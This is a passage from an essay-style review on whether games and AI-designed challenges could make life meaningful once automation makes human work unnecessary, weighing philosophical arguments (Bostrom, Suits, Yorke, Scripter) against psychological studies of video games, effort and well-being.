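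Bostrom accepts that this follows from the theory but questions the theory itself. He argues that people in deep utopia could still orient themselves toward the good by loving and appreciating it, with better opportunities to do so than people have now, and he asks why that should not be enough. Hammerton adds that Bostrom develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a meaningful life does not have to produce anything good.

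Bostrom may have conceded too much, because redundant effort can still produce something. If two lifeguards are on duty and one pulls a swimmer out of the sea, she has saved his life, even though her colleague would otherwise have done it. A father who sings his daughter to sleep has comforted her, even if a machine in the next room sings better. If an act added meaning only when the world would have been worse without it, many lives today would lose their meaning, since most teachers and nurses took jobs that somebody else would have filled. This reply is limited, though, because people in a solved world could still provide comfort and pleasure, but hardly anyone would need rescuing.

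Metz's own writing also allows more activities to confer meaning than the short version of his theory suggests. In a related discussion, he holds that the good, the true and the beautiful confer great meaning at least partly through a value that does not depend on their long-term results. His examples include gaining deep insight into the workings of nature and creating a masterpiece. A painter in deep utopia could presumably still create a masterpiece, even though a machine could have made one faster. Some games might also qualify. A brilliant chess combination or a gymnast's routine can be beautiful, but a fast time on a crossword puzzle is neither beautiful nor insightful. If this is right, challenges would give more meaning when the player makes or understands something worthwhile, which is a stricter test than enjoyment.

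Bostrom suggests that love and appreciation could be enough for meaning. People today would think badly of a woman who loves justice and follows every trial with passion but never helps anyone, because others need help that she could give. In deep utopia nobody would need her help, so she would have nothing to reproach herself for. But having nothing to reproach herself for doesn't add meaning to her life, and the example won't persuade someone who thinks meaning requires doing something. Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory against its rivals. He also points out that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure and beauty against a deficit of meaning, which we would need to know to tell whether they make up for it.

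Even if Bostrom's answer succeeds, it does little to show that games give life meaning. A person can love what is good without taking on any challenge, so designed challenges would be one pleasant way to spend time in a life that got its meaning from something else.

### Yorke's dilemma

Suits himself worried about whether games could hold people's interest. The Grasshopper fears "an endless and endlessly boring summer" and urges people to start inventing wonderful new games before it arrives. He never describes one. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, thinks this silence is fatal to the claim that a life of games is the ideal. One can set out his objection as a dilemma:

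1. The games of Utopia will be either much like ours or very different.
2. If they are much like ours, they will not keep people interested through an endless life.
3. If they are very different, we cannot know what they are like, so we have no good reason to take a life of playing them as our ideal.
4. Either way, Suits has not given us a reason to accept his ideal.

In support of the second premise, Yorke separates two kinds of game that Utopians could play. "Games-by-default" are today's chores and jobs, such as fixing a sink, which become games once a machine could do them instantly. "Games-by-design" are invented as games. Suits must have thought that chores would not be enough, or nobody would need to invent games. But Yorke argues that existing games-by-design would not be enough either. He excludes boxing because it injures people, and the board game Diplomacy because players have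 to lie to each other. Tic-tac-toe is boring once players know the solution, and Snakes and Ladders gives them nothing to decide. He rules out even chess, because people with endless time and complete knowledge would learn the best move in every position.

Several of these exclusions look too strict. Danaher has objected that medicine in such a world could repair a boxer's injuries, and that a lie in Diplomacy is hardly immoral when the rules lead everyone to expect it. He also points out that a machine's solution to a game may be too complicated for a human to use. And a game does not have to stay interesting forever. Music keeps its value even though people tire of any one song after a week of repetition. People need only a lasting supply of games, and an AI could keep adding to it.

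Yorke supports the third premise by describing a cultural gap between us and Utopians. He imagines a caveman who enjoys a sport called Throw-a-Rock and tries to design a game to entertain people today. We would be no better at designing games for Utopians. Many of our games are contests, which may appeal to us because we compete for jobs and partners. People who had never known scarcity might find them brutish. Suits similarly predicts that Utopians will look back on the inventors of basketball and Rubik's cube with indulgent condescension.

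The gap would be a serious obstacle if people today had to design the games. Yorke notes that Suits must assume Utopia's supercomputers cannot design good enough games, because otherwise we would not need to begin now. Proposals for AI-designed challenges assume that AI can, which removes the problem of who will design the games, but we still would not know what we were being asked to look forward to.

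Rust (2024) replied to the dilemma in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, published in the Journal of the Philosophy of Sport. He argues that the games of Utopia are intelligible to us because we already play what Suits calls open games. A closed game such as chess has a goal that ends it. In an open game, the players try to keep the game going, as when two people see how long they can sustain a table tennis rally or children make up a story together. Rust thinks players can also change the rules as they go, much as each author of a chain novel continues what the others have written. His example is a woman in *The Good Place*, a television comedy about the afterlife, who spends thousands of years mastering one skill after another and then takes up designing challenges for other people.

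Another philosopher of sport, Steffen Borge, grants that we can understand such games but doubts that they would interest anyone. Rust argues that open games could interest even immortals. The example of a television character cannot establish that, and no one has lived long enough to test it. But the reply weakens the dilemma, because an open game can start out familiar and gradually become strange. Each generation of players would understand the changes it made, even if the first players would not recognize the result.

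The claim that familiar games would wear out also depends heavily on life being endless. Rust observes that the phrase about an endless summer is the only hint he knows of that Suits's ideal involves immortality. In Suits's sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper*, the Grasshopper suggests that life can be a timed game that ends at death. The claim is much less plausible for a life of ninety years, or even two hundred. People have played bridge or Go for sixty years and still had more to learn about it.

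The third premise is doubtful for a different reason. An eight-year-old girl can sensibly want to become a mathematician, though she cannot yet understand any of the theorems she will one day care about. The comparison is imperfect, because she can look at living mathematicians and we have no Utopians to look at. Still, lacking a detailed picture of the ideal seems a reason to hold it with modest confidence rather than to reject it.

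None of this helps against Knell and Rüther. A game that fascinated its players for a thousand years might still produce nothing of value.

### What a good substitute does not prevent

Yorke writes about people who already live in Utopia, while Scripter writes about a society still moving towards it, where machines have taken many jobs but most people still define themselves by work. Scripter is responding to the common consolation that people who lose their jobs can find meaning in family, hobbies, civic life or play, and that these may even be better sources of meaning than work was.

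Scripter accepts that such sources exist and that meaning need not come from work. But he argues that people get meaning from projects and identities they have built up over years and cannot exchange at will. Automation may destroy these quickly, and for a whole occupation at once, so people can suffer a real loss even when good alternatives exist. He calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life a "meaning whack", and the disappearance of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe".

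Scripter's example is a long-haul trucker who loses his job to self-driving trucks. The trucker faces two obstacles to finding a new source of meaning. First, his society treats a job as a sign of respectability, so he may come to see himself as a failure or a freeloader. Second, life on the road may have been what the philosopher Bernard Williams calls a "ground project", an undertaking so central to someone that it gives him a reason to go on living. If so, the trucker cannot make sport or music into another one just by deciding to, and he may have neither the training for them nor any interest. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, and he thinks a basic income may be necessary but would not solve it. Consistent with his account, the review *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that losing a job involuntarily significantly harms life satisfaction and health.

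If an AI offered a trucker a simulated haul across the Rockies, with snow, failing brakes and a deadline, he might love it. But however good the game was, he would still miss knowing that a town had groceries because he had driven all night.

But a loss of this kind does not show that the substitute lacks meaning. Someone who emigrates at fifty may never be as quick or as funny in her second language as in her first. That is a real loss, but she may still build a good life, and her children will not feel the loss. Scripter similarly limits his argument about work to the transition, and accepts that generations who have never known work may have nothing to lament.

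The blogger Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is more optimistic about the transition itself. He argues that meanings fade and new ones replace them all the time, and that work is meaningful only for a minority of people. Scripter would agree that many jobs feel pointless. But even if Chapman is right about the majority, the minority could be very large, and people who loved their jobs would find little comfort in knowing that most others hated theirs.

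This theory of meaning is rather favorable to games pursued over a longer period. If meaning comes from projects central to people's lives, then a woman who has climbed since she was twelve, and whose friends and habits all come from climbing, has a ground project that does not depend on a job. Knell and Rüther would object that her climbs produce nothing of value. Scripter notes that his approach is compatible with requiring objective value, but he does not insist on it. The critics therefore cannot simply combine their objections, because the theory that best explains the trucker's loss also allows the climber's life to be meaningful.

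Scripter's argument also requires whoever designs the challenges to provide continuity, because an identity takes years to form. An AI that gave people a brilliant new game every week would cure their boredom but leave them with nothing to build a life around. The challenges still need variety to address Yorke's worry about boredom. Mountaineering and music offer both variety and continuity, as would an open game that changed slowly.

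### What the critics would have people do instead

Knell and Rüther would rather people looked after one another. They expect an automated society to be rich enough to expand nursing, childcare, teaching and therapy, and would share out the work so everyone could do some part-time. The need for care is finite, so people would still have a lot of free time. Knell and Rüther would fill it with science and art, which most people would study and enjoy without contributing to either. They think modern Western culture overrates striving, and point out that following a difficult theory or a symphony takes real mental effort. They admit that people with no gift for care and no interest in art or science would have less meaning in their lives than others.

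The care proposal suits shallow redundancy well. It assumes that machines cannot adequately replace human carers because they lack consciousness and empathy. But in deep utopia, machines do every useful task better, and there are few sick people to look after. Some care would survive because people want it from a particular person. An old man may want his son to sit with him rather than a better-qualified companion. But this kind of care depends on an existing relationship, so it could not become a part-time job for the whole population.

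Yorke suggests that Utopians could also work on themselves, by achieving and maintaining what he calls psychic self-mastery. But Suits's utopia already has a cure for every psychological disturbance, and Bostrom's has brain editing, so anyone could quickly have a calm and disciplined mind. A monk who refused the procedure and meditated for thirty years would be taking on an unnecessary obstacle. If he did so because he valued the practice, he would be playing a game by Suits's definition. Danaher considers a more drastic transformation, in which people merge with machines to become useful again. He finds it unattractive, mainly because it would undo their liberation from work. It would also change the question, since people who could keep up with the machines would no longer be redundant.

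Appreciation of art survives best, because although a machine can write a better quartet and brain editing could give a listener the training to follow it, no machine can listen for her. But Knell and Rüther acknowledge that the philosopher Susan Wolf denies that merely taking in works of art makes a life meaningful. People today often come to love a sonata by practicing it for a year. In deep utopia they could love it just as much without practicing, so anyone who still practiced would be doing it for the sake of playing.

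## Whether games and sport satisfy competence and autonomy during play

Even critics such as Knell and Rüther accept that games are good to play. Psychologists have tested that assumption, mostly with video games, by asking people how competent and how free they felt during play and how much they enjoyed it. Much of this research builds on four studies in Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski's *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006).

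### Four studies of video games

In the first study, 89 students played Super Mario 64 for 20 minutes in a laboratory and filled in questionnaires before and after. To measure competence, the researchers had them rate statements such as "I felt very capable and effective" on a seven-point scale. The statements about autonomy, such as "I did things in the game because they interested me", concerned autonomy within the game. The students had little say over whether to play Mario, since they came for course credit and the researchers picked the game.

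In the second study, fifty students played two adventure games, *Zelda: The Ocarina of Time*, which was near the top of the review rankings, and *A Bug's Life*, which was near the bottom. They enjoyed *Zelda* more, rating it 4.56 against 3.60. The games also differed in how much autonomy and competence they gave players. The controls were about equally easy to use, so they do not explain the preference.

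In the third study, 58 students attended up to four sessions and played a different game in each: Mario again, a fighting game, a space shooter and a racing game. The researchers could then compare each student's experience of different games, so the results can't be explained by cheerful people rating everything highly. They estimated that competence and autonomy accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in how much the same person enjoyed different games.

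The fourth study, done outside the laboratory, surveyed 730 members of an online community, nearly all men, about online games in which large numbers of people play together. Respondents played these games for an average of 19 hours a week.

| Participants | What they played | Autonomy and enjoyment | Competence and enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 students | Super Mario 64 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 50 students | Two adventure games | 0.35 | 0.54 |
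| 58 students | Four games of different kinds | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 730 online players | Their own online game | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Each figure measures how strongly one need predicted enjoyment with the other held constant. In the first row, students one standard deviation above average in autonomy tended to be about half a standard deviation above average in enjoyment. The second row concerns how much more a student enjoyed Zelda than *A Bug's Life*. The third row's figures are in points on the rating scale, so they are not directly comparable with the others. In the fourth study, relatedness also predicted enjoyment, but more weakly (0.12).

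So people enjoy games more when the games make them feel competent and free. It is less clear whether games usually do this. The online players rated their autonomy and competence fairly high, at 5.28 and 5.16 out of 7, but people who get little from a game tend to stop playing it and would not be in such a survey. The students are a better guide to people who have not chosen the game. When they could continue with Mario or switch to a game they had only read about, 54 switched and 31 stayed. Those who stayed had felt more competent.

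In all three laboratory studies, the average student's mood was no better after playing than before. Vitality, the feeling of being alive and full of energy, fell after Mario, both adventure games and three of the four games in the third study. Self-esteem rose after Zelda but fell after every game in the third study. Players who felt competent did considerably better than the rest, and in Zelda, feeling competent strongly predicted improved mood. Rigby and Ryan later wrote that these studies confirmed the psychological benefits of play, to the extent that play satisfies needs, which is an important qualification given the average student's results.

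I would not expect half an hour of compulsory Mario to do much for anyone, and the students may have been tired because they were playing in a laboratory. But the studies also have weaknesses that affect the positive results. A student who found Mario interesting would agree that she did things because they interested her, which counts towards autonomy, and would disagree that the game was boring, which counts towards enjoyment, so the two scores are bound to correlate to some extent. The researchers also did not compare games with anything else, so we cannot tell whether Zelda satisfies the need for competence better than cooking a difficult dinner or a day's work does. That comparison would matter to people who had to replace their work with games.

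The survey of online players also gives a reason not to judge games by how long people play them. Autonomy was the best predictor of enjoyment but did not predict weekly hours of play. Players keen on power, competition and mastering the game's mechanics played for more hours than others and reported worse moods afterwards.

### Satisfaction and frustration in the same game

The 2006 questionnaire could show that a player felt little competence, but it did not measure need frustration. Ballou, Denisova and colleagues (2023) added this measure in *The Basic Needs in Games Scale (BANGS)*, which they tested on 1,246 people over five studies. Its six subscales, of three statements each, measure the satisfaction and frustration of each need separately. Players can answer about a single session, one game over time, or all their recent gaming.

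To measure competence, a player rates how much she felt she "was getting better" at the game and, separately, how much she felt she "kept failing to accomplish" what she wanted. For autonomy, she rates how much she could choose how to play and how much she felt forced to take certain actions. The relatedness statements cover game characters as well as other players, because people who play alone can become attached to characters.

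Players' satisfaction and frustration scores had a correlation of only −0.33 for competence and −0.48 for autonomy. It would be close to −1 if frustration were just the opposite of satisfaction. A hard game can produce both. Suppose a player has lost to the same opponent twenty times, but has lasted a little longer each time. She is getting better, though she keeps failing. If she had lost in the first ten seconds every time, she would have only the frustration. If she had won easily at the first attempt, she would have had no frustration, but perhaps not much satisfaction either, because there would have been nothing to get better at.

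However, players who reported more frustration had less intrinsic motivation to play, with correlations of about −0.4. Yet many people seek out games that infuriate them. Ballou and colleagues suggest that an obstacle can be frustrating in the everyday sense without making players feel ineffective, controlled or excluded, and that this kind of frustration may motivate them. That seems right, but their questionnaire would have trouble identifying it, because someone who loves a brutal fight still has to agree that she kept failing.

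The subscale for autonomy frustration is the weakest. One of its three statements is that many actions in the game were boring, but an action can be boring without being forced. Ballou and colleagues struggled to find a consistent set among their 16 candidate statements. They think this may be because people nearly always play voluntarily, so active coercion is rare. If so, coercion is rare in today's games partly because players are free to do something else.

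The new scale also defines competence slightly differently, measuring whether players feel they are improving, while the older questionnaire measures whether they feel capable. A chess player whose rating hasn't changed in ten years might score well on the older questionnaire and badly on the new scale. Improvement probably matters more to anyone who plans to rely on challenges for meaning for decades, and it is harder to sustain than a feeling of capability.

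All of this still relies on what players report. Their scores explained half of the variation in intrinsic motivation, which players also rated, but only 8.4 percent of the variation in the playing time that Xbox consoles logged over two weeks. The low figure is not surprising, because family, work and sleep also affect how long people play, but it is a reason not to treat questionnaire results as predictions of behavior. Ryan and Rigby, two of the scale's developers, also hold positions at Immersyve, a company that tests games for the industry.

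### What makes a player feel competent

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for the state of being completely absorbed in an activity. He thought people were most likely to reach it when they had clear goals, immediate feedback and a challenge that matched their skill. Self-determination theory has a similar concept called optimal challenge. Archery meets all three of Csikszentmihalyi's conditions. The archer knows what she is aiming at and sees at once where the arrow has landed. If hitting the center becomes too easy, she can move back ten meters.

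To find out whether such features cause a feeling of competence, researchers have to change the game and measure the effect on players. Rigby and Ryan describe two experiments that did this. In 2010, Tamborini and colleagues found that better controls increased competence and that adding other players increased relatedness. In 2012, Peng and colleagues used an exercise video game with features they could turn on and off. Letting players customize their character was meant to support autonomy, and adjusting the difficulty to the player was meant to support competence. Both features affected how well the game met these needs, which in turn affected how much people enjoyed it and wanted to play it again. This is better evidence than a survey can give, because the researchers decided who got which version.

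Rogers (2015), in *The motivational pull of video game feedback, rules, and social interaction*, found that games with flexible rules made players feel competent. This may be because a player who can choose among several approaches is more likely to find one she can manage, though I would have guessed that flexible rules mainly affect autonomy. Good controls seem to be necessary but not sufficient, and Rigby calls learning them a game's "price of admission". In the Mario study, players who found the controls intuitive enjoyed the game much more, but most of this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for competence and autonomy. In *A Bug's Life*, easy controls did not make people keener to play.

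A game's subject seems to matter less than one might think. Przybylski, Ryan and Rigby reduced the violence in games and found that players were just as motivated, as long as the challenges, choices and teamwork stayed the same. This is encouraging for designed challenges, because it suggests that people could also enjoy a medical puzzle with no real patient, at least while they are playing.

It is harder to establish that moderate difficulty is best. The experiment by Peng and colleagues comes closest, but it compared a game that adapted to its players with one whose difficulty was fixed. The fixed level may have been too hard or too easy for most players. To show that moderate difficulty is best, researchers would have to give people of similar ability a range of difficulties, from trivial to hopeless, and find that enjoyment peaked in between.

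The older competence questionnaire also partly measures balance. One of its statements is that the player's ability is well matched with the game's challenges, so anyone who thinks a game is well balanced automatically gets a higher competence score. Ballou and colleagues warn that this makes research on whether balance produces competence harder to interpret, because it partly compares balance with itself. The version in the 2006 studies had the same flaw, with a statement that the game had kept the player on her toes without overwhelming her.

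The claim is surely true at the extremes. A player learns little from an opponent she always beats, or from one who always beats her immediately. Between those extremes, people seem to want different levels of difficulty at different times. The same woman may want a hard crossword on Sunday morning and an easy one after a long day. A designer who knew only that people prefer moderate difficulty on average would not know which one to give her.

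### Sport and exercise

Psychologists applied self-determination theory to sport before they applied it to video games. Research on need frustration also began partly in sport. In 2011, Bartholomew and colleagues published a study of need thwarting among athletes, subtitled "Assessing the Darker Side of Athletic Experience". Ryan and colleagues consider intrinsic motivation the main motivation for both sport and play, since most people get no prize or approval for doing either.

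Sport has some advantages over video games as a source of competence. A swimmer has a clear goal, and a stopwatch gives her objective feedback. Difficulty is more of a problem, because one player in a tennis match has to lose, whereas a video game can let every player win eventually. Leagues, handicaps and age groups help by matching people with opponents of similar ability, but half the players still lose. Climbers and runners avoid this by competing against a cliff or their own best times. But a runner of seventy will usually get slower however well she trains, a limit that puzzle players mostly don't face. Her scores would probably decline on a questionnaire that measures competence as improvement, though she might still feel highly capable for her age.

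For these reasons, the figures for video games should not be read as figures for sport. Of the experiments described here, the one by Peng and colleagues comes closest to sport because its game involved physical exercise. But software ran the game, and software can change the difficulty or offer new choices from one minute to the next. A Sunday football team has to play with whoever turns up, though having teammates may matter more to the players than the level of difficulty.

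### Whether people value effort itself

Competence usually takes effort, and effort is often unpleasant. A meta-analysis described in Popular Science's *Study confirms that thinking hard is unpleasant* found that people generally dislike mental effort, though the dislike was weaker in studies from Asian countries. Bijleveld, one of the researchers, thinks the millions of people who play chess anyway may have learned that this kind of effort brings rewards. But when they have free time, most people choose something easier. *Leisure and meaning in life* (Iso-Ahola and Baumeister, 2023) reports that watching television is the most common leisure activity in modern society.

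People avoid effort, yet they value things more because of it, which the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and his colleagues call the effort paradox. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) use the paradox to argue that AI may take away difficulties that do people good. In the most relevant experiments they cite, making an objectively meaningless task harder was enough to make people see more purpose and meaning in it. Meaning rises with effort up to a point, then falls when the effort becomes overwhelming. Campbell, Chung and Inzlicht describe the same pattern in *Why a work challenge is a good thing*. People also valued their own mediocre writing as highly as more polished prose written by an AI, and wanted as much money for it.

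These results suggest that people can find meaning in a task nobody needs them to do, as long as it is hard enough, which supports the case for designed challenges. But the tasks in the experiments were pointless, and if added difficulty makes a pointless task feel meaningful, the feeling is a poor guide to whether the task has any point. Joe the grass counter might feel that his year had been full of purpose. Hurka could say that difficulty has real value and that the participants were dimly aware of it, while Knell and Rüther could say that the participants were mistaken. The experiments cannot settle this disagreement because they measure only the feeling.

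It is also unclear how much people want effort for its own sake. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, participants sorted numbers, and a quarter of them chose to exert effort even when it earned them no extra money. Some found the sorting interesting, but others didn't want to sit and wait for the next round, or wanted to stay in practice for it. The researchers also mention that some participants may have been trying to impress them. Avoiding boredom would be a good reason to take up challenges once AI makes effort unnecessary, but it gives less support to the idea that people have a deep need to struggle.

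People also differ in how much meaning they draw from effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort* reports five studies of 3,323 students, other adults and military veterans, and finds that this tendency is a stable trait, closely related to industriousness. People with more of it take on harder activities and find them more meaningful. A life of designed challenges would presumably suit them well, but it might be a strain for people with less of it.

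Some of the difference may come from experience. *The pleasure of effort* describes research on "learned industriousness", in which rats and children rewarded for a hard task later persisted longer than those rewarded for an easy one. In more recent experiments, researchers measured people's exertion from their heart and circulation, and rewarded them for trying hard whether or not they did well. These people then became more willing to make an effort.

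This makes it risky to generalize from today's players. Nearly all of them grew up with schools, parents and employers who rewarded effort at least some of the time, and they may have brought a taste for it to their games. Nobody can yet test whether children would acquire that taste in a world where effort gained nothing outside games. They might not, or they might acquire it from the games themselves, which reward effort all the time.

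### Whether players ever find games meaningful

Iso-Ahola and Baumeister divide the need for meaning into needs for purpose, value, efficacy and self-worth, and argue that leisure activities satisfy these to very different degrees. A hard game clearly gives players a sense of efficacy, which is close to competence, and winning may add to their self-worth. Games less obviously give them purpose or value.

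Some players say that games and sport satisfy competence and autonomy during play. Devasia, Kenderova and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Not Be This Version of Myself Today*, surveyed 166 adults about a video game experience that had been very meaningful to them. Just over 78 percent believed that it still affected their lives. GeekWire reported this as 78 percent having had "meaningful, life-changing experiences" from video games, which makes such experiences sound much more common than the survey can show. The survey asked every participant about a meaningful experience, so it can't measure how many players have never had one.

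The largest group of participants, 53 people, found a game meaningful because its story had given them some insight. One said that *Disco Elysium*, a detective game, had made them consider their values and how they wanted to live. Another 43, including one who used to solve Nancy Drew mysteries with her sisters, mentioned playing with or against people they were close to. Only 17 mentioned a sense of accomplishment. This fits Oliver and colleagues' findings on fun and meaningful games.

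But I think the survey probably understates accomplishment. The researchers gave participants a definition of "meaningful" that listed things like self-reflection, deep social bonds, nostalgia and awe, but not accomplishment. Someone whose proudest memory was of beating a very hard game might well have concluded that the researchers weren't asking about that. In other research that Devasia and colleagues cite, mastery was strongly associated with entertainment that people found meaningful, and some players described beating a difficult challenge as a meaningful accomplishment.

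The participants were also recalling events from an average of seven and a half years earlier, and nearly a quarter went back more than a decade. They may remember some of these games as better than they seemed at the time. Only two people felt nostalgic about the game when they played it, but 36 did when they answered the survey. By contrast, the number who found a sense of meaning in it changed little, from 44 at the time to 40 looking back, although they were often not the same people.

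So play can feel meaningful as well as enjoyable, but the meaning seems to come more from the story and the company of other players than from the challenge. An AI that designed challenges for these people would also have to give them something to think about and someone to play with.

Much of the meaning also came from the players' circumstances. More than half had been at a formative stage of life, such as adolescence or a first job, and over a third had been going through a stressful time. They connected what happened in the game with what was happening to them. One participant valued a game as an escape from reality "where I could actually accomplish things". The game mattered so much to this player because it gave them a feeling of competence that the rest of life was supposed to provide but didn't. If nobody's efforts were necessary, a game could still make someone feel effective, but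 it could no longer substitute for success at something more useful.

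## Whether the benefit carries over to a life without work

Feeling capable during a game is worth something in itself. But people who relied mainly on designed challenges for meaning would need the benefit to continue after the game ended, and to occur even when their lives contained little else. There is far more evidence on whether play improves a life that also contains work, school or family than on whether play could replace them.

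### Console lotteries in Japan

Comparing people who play a lot with people who play little does not settle even the easier question. In a 2019 Canadian health survey, boys who played video games for 14 hours a week or more were less likely than boys who played for under three hours to report high life satisfaction, autonomy, competence and relatedness, according to *Associations between digital media use behaviours, screen time and positive mental health*. Gaming may have made these boys less satisfied, or they may have played more because they were already less satisfied.

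Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, used console lotteries to tell these explanations apart. During the pandemic, the Nintendo Switch and the PlayStation 5 were so scarce that Japanese shops held lotteries for the right to buy one. Among the people who entered, chance largely decided who got a console, so winners and losers should have been alike in other respects. Of 30 background characteristics, only three differed noticeably in the Switch lotteries and only one in the PlayStation lotteries. The researchers collected 97,602 survey responses from people aged 10 to 69, but their causal estimates use only the 8,192 responses from people who had entered a lottery.

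People who won the chance to buy a console played about half an hour a day more than those who lost. Switch winners scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower on a scale of psychological distress. PlayStation winners scored about 0.1 lower on distress and about 0.2 higher on life satisfaction.

These figures understate the effect of owning a console, because some lottery losers found one elsewhere and some winners never bought one. If winning raised a person's chance of owning a Switch by 30 percentage points, three winners in ten would owe their console to the lottery. An average gain of 0.18 across all winners would then mean a gain of 0.60 for each of those three. Egami and colleagues estimated the effect of owning a Switch at 0.60 standard deviations, which is large enough for people to notice. For the PlayStation, they estimated improvements of 0.12 in distress and 0.23 in life satisfaction.

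The calculation assumes that winning helped people only by giving them a console. But winning is pleasant in itself and losing repeatedly is annoying, so the losers' disappointment may account for some of the gap. Even so, the lotteries are much better evidence than an ordinary survey. When the researchers ignored the lotteries and compared people who played more with people who played less, two of their five estimates linked play to slightly more distress. With only that comparison, they might have concluded that games were harmful.

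The pandemic limits what we can learn from this. People were unusually distressed, and the most distressed gained the most from playing. People also had less to give up for gaming when restrictions already prevented activities such as football. Egami and colleagues accept that their estimates may be too high for ordinary times. They also found that the benefit shrank once people played more than three hours a day.

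Lockdown was close to the reverse of life in a post-instrumental world. It took away company and exercise, which would be plentiful in Bostrom's utopia, and left most adults with their jobs. These differences weaken the argument that lockdown makes the study more relevant because people in a post-instrumental world would also have fewer demands on their time.

### What an extra hour does

Studies that follow the same players over time have found much less benefit. For *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) obtained the playing times of 38,935 people from seven publishers and surveyed the players up to three times over six weeks. This let them test whether each player felt better or worse than usual after a fortnight of playing more than usual.

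On average, an extra hour of play a day raised mood by 0.03 points on a 13-point scale and lowered life satisfaction by 0.04 points on an 11-point scale, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. At that rate, a typical player would have to add ten hours a day to notice a change in mood. Players' reasons for playing mattered somewhat more. Those who found a game more interesting or enjoyable than usual were a little happier two weeks later, though probably not by enough to notice.

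The playing times are reliable because the publishers' computers recorded them. But the sample may not be typical, since at most 3 percent of the people invited for each game took part. The researchers also could not control for everything that changes from one fortnight to the next, such as how much free time someone has.

In *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) used Nintendo's records for 703 American adults to look for a link between playing time and well-being over periods from an hour to a year. They found none, but could not rule one out, because more than half of the participants had not played any of Nintendo's own games in the previous two weeks. Well-being was associated with whether players thought gaming supported or interfered with their work or school, social life, thinking, emotions and daily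 routines.

That questionnaire is new and unvalidated, and contented people may give cheerful answers about everything. But if the finding holds, play is good partly because it helps with other things. A man who comes back from his Sunday football match readier for work on Monday gets a benefit that he could not get if he played football on Monday too instead of working.

The Japanese study and the panel studies are fairly easy to reconcile. The lottery winners got something they had wanted and could not buy, whereas the players in the panels already owned their games and just played a bit more or less. Someone who has always wanted a piano may be happier for years after she gets one, yet gain nothing from practicing for four hours instead of three. Most people stop playing when something else starts to appeal more, so the last hour of play should be worth about as much to them as whatever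 they would have done instead, even if games as a whole are worth a great deal.

For the same reason, the panel studies provide little evidence about a life spent playing games. In the study by Vuorre and colleagues, the average person's playing time varied by only about half an hour, and nobody gave up a job to play.

### Ballou's panel

If hours matter so little, something else about play must explain why it helps some people and harms others. *How Do Video Games Affect Mental Health?* (Ballou, Hakman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 proposed mechanisms and criticizes researchers for rarely spelling out their causal claims. Nick Ballou's thesis, *The Basic Needs in Games (BANG) Model of Video Games*, proposes that games affect mental health mainly by satisfying or frustrating the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. On this model, the total number of hours would predict very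 little, because an hour of play could help a player if she learned something among friends or hurt her if strangers shouted at her.

Ballou tested the model on about 400 Xbox players for 12 weeks. He monitored their play through the Xbox network and surveyed them every two weeks. As in the other panels, playing time was not meaningfully related to later mental health. But when players felt more need satisfaction than usual in their games, they also felt more than usual in their lives in general, and this higher satisfaction in life was associated with better mental health.

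This is the most direct evidence that satisfaction carries over from games to life, but satisfaction with life could also carry over to games. A woman who has just fallen in love may enjoy everything more during those two weeks, including her games. The two measures also overlap, because games are part of life. Someone who has finally beaten a hard level may well be thinking of it when a researcher asks how capable she has felt lately. For people whose lives consisted mainly of designed challenges, the overlap would be almost complete, and the satisfaction would have little else to carry over to.

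### When the rest of life satisfies people badly

Rigby and Ryan's need density hypothesis concerns people who already get most of their satisfaction from games. Games provide satisfaction quickly and reliably, and the hypothesis is that play becomes a problem when games meet someone's needs well and the rest of life meets them badly. An example would be a boy who is bored and ignored at school but every evening captains a team that depends on him. The hypothesis predicts more trouble for him than for a teammate who likes school, and more than for a classmate who is just as miserable but gets little out of games, because the combination would do harm beyond that of the misery alone.

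In *Are Video Games and School Conflictual or Complementary Contexts*, researchers tested this on 309 Belgian adolescents who played every day, nearly all of them boys. The teenagers rated how well games and school each met their needs and answered questions about problematic gaming, meaning play that they could not control or that damaged other parts of their lives. Those whose needs were met better by games than by school reported more problematic gaming, paid less attention in class and felt more exhausted by schoolwork. The researchers concluded that the results supported the hypothesis.

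The results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that only school mattered. Among teenagers whose needs were frustrated at school, problematic gaming was higher when games satisfied those needs, as the hypothesis predicts, but it was also higher when games did not. Suppose that each point of satisfaction at school lowers a boy's problematic gaming score by half a point, and that satisfaction in games has no effect. A boy who is one point above average in games and one point below average at school will score half a point above average for problematic gaming. The imbalance would appear to have hurt him, even though only school affected his score. In the Belgian data, satisfaction in games was not by itself correlated with problematic gaming.

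The hypothesis also assumes that games satisfy needs better than ordinary life, but these teenagers did not report that. On average, they rated their need satisfaction at 3.95 out of 5 in games and 3.85 at school, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who reported more satisfaction in games tended to report more at school too.

Other tests gave different results. Mills, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the pull and push underlying problem video game use*, surveyed 922 adults and found that people whose games satisfied their needs tended to have more problematic play, even when their daily lives frustrated them little. The link was only somewhat stronger among people whose daily lives frustrated them more.

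Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Investigating the Motivational and Psychosocial Dynamics of Dysregulated Gaming*, ran a stricter test, publishing their analysis plan in advance and drawing participants from a representative sample of British 14- and 15-year-olds. Among the 525 who played online, the combination made no significant difference. Need frustration in daily life did matter, accounting for 13 percent of the variation in problematic gaming, whereas a mere lack of satisfaction accounted for 2.4 percent. Przybylski and Weinstein describe the study by Mills and colleagues as an earlier failure to replicate the effect, although Mills and colleagues reported finding one. An effect that small would be easy to miss among 525 players, so the two studies do not really contradict each other. The safest reading is that a frustrating life is associated with problematic gaming, and that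 how good the games are adds little.

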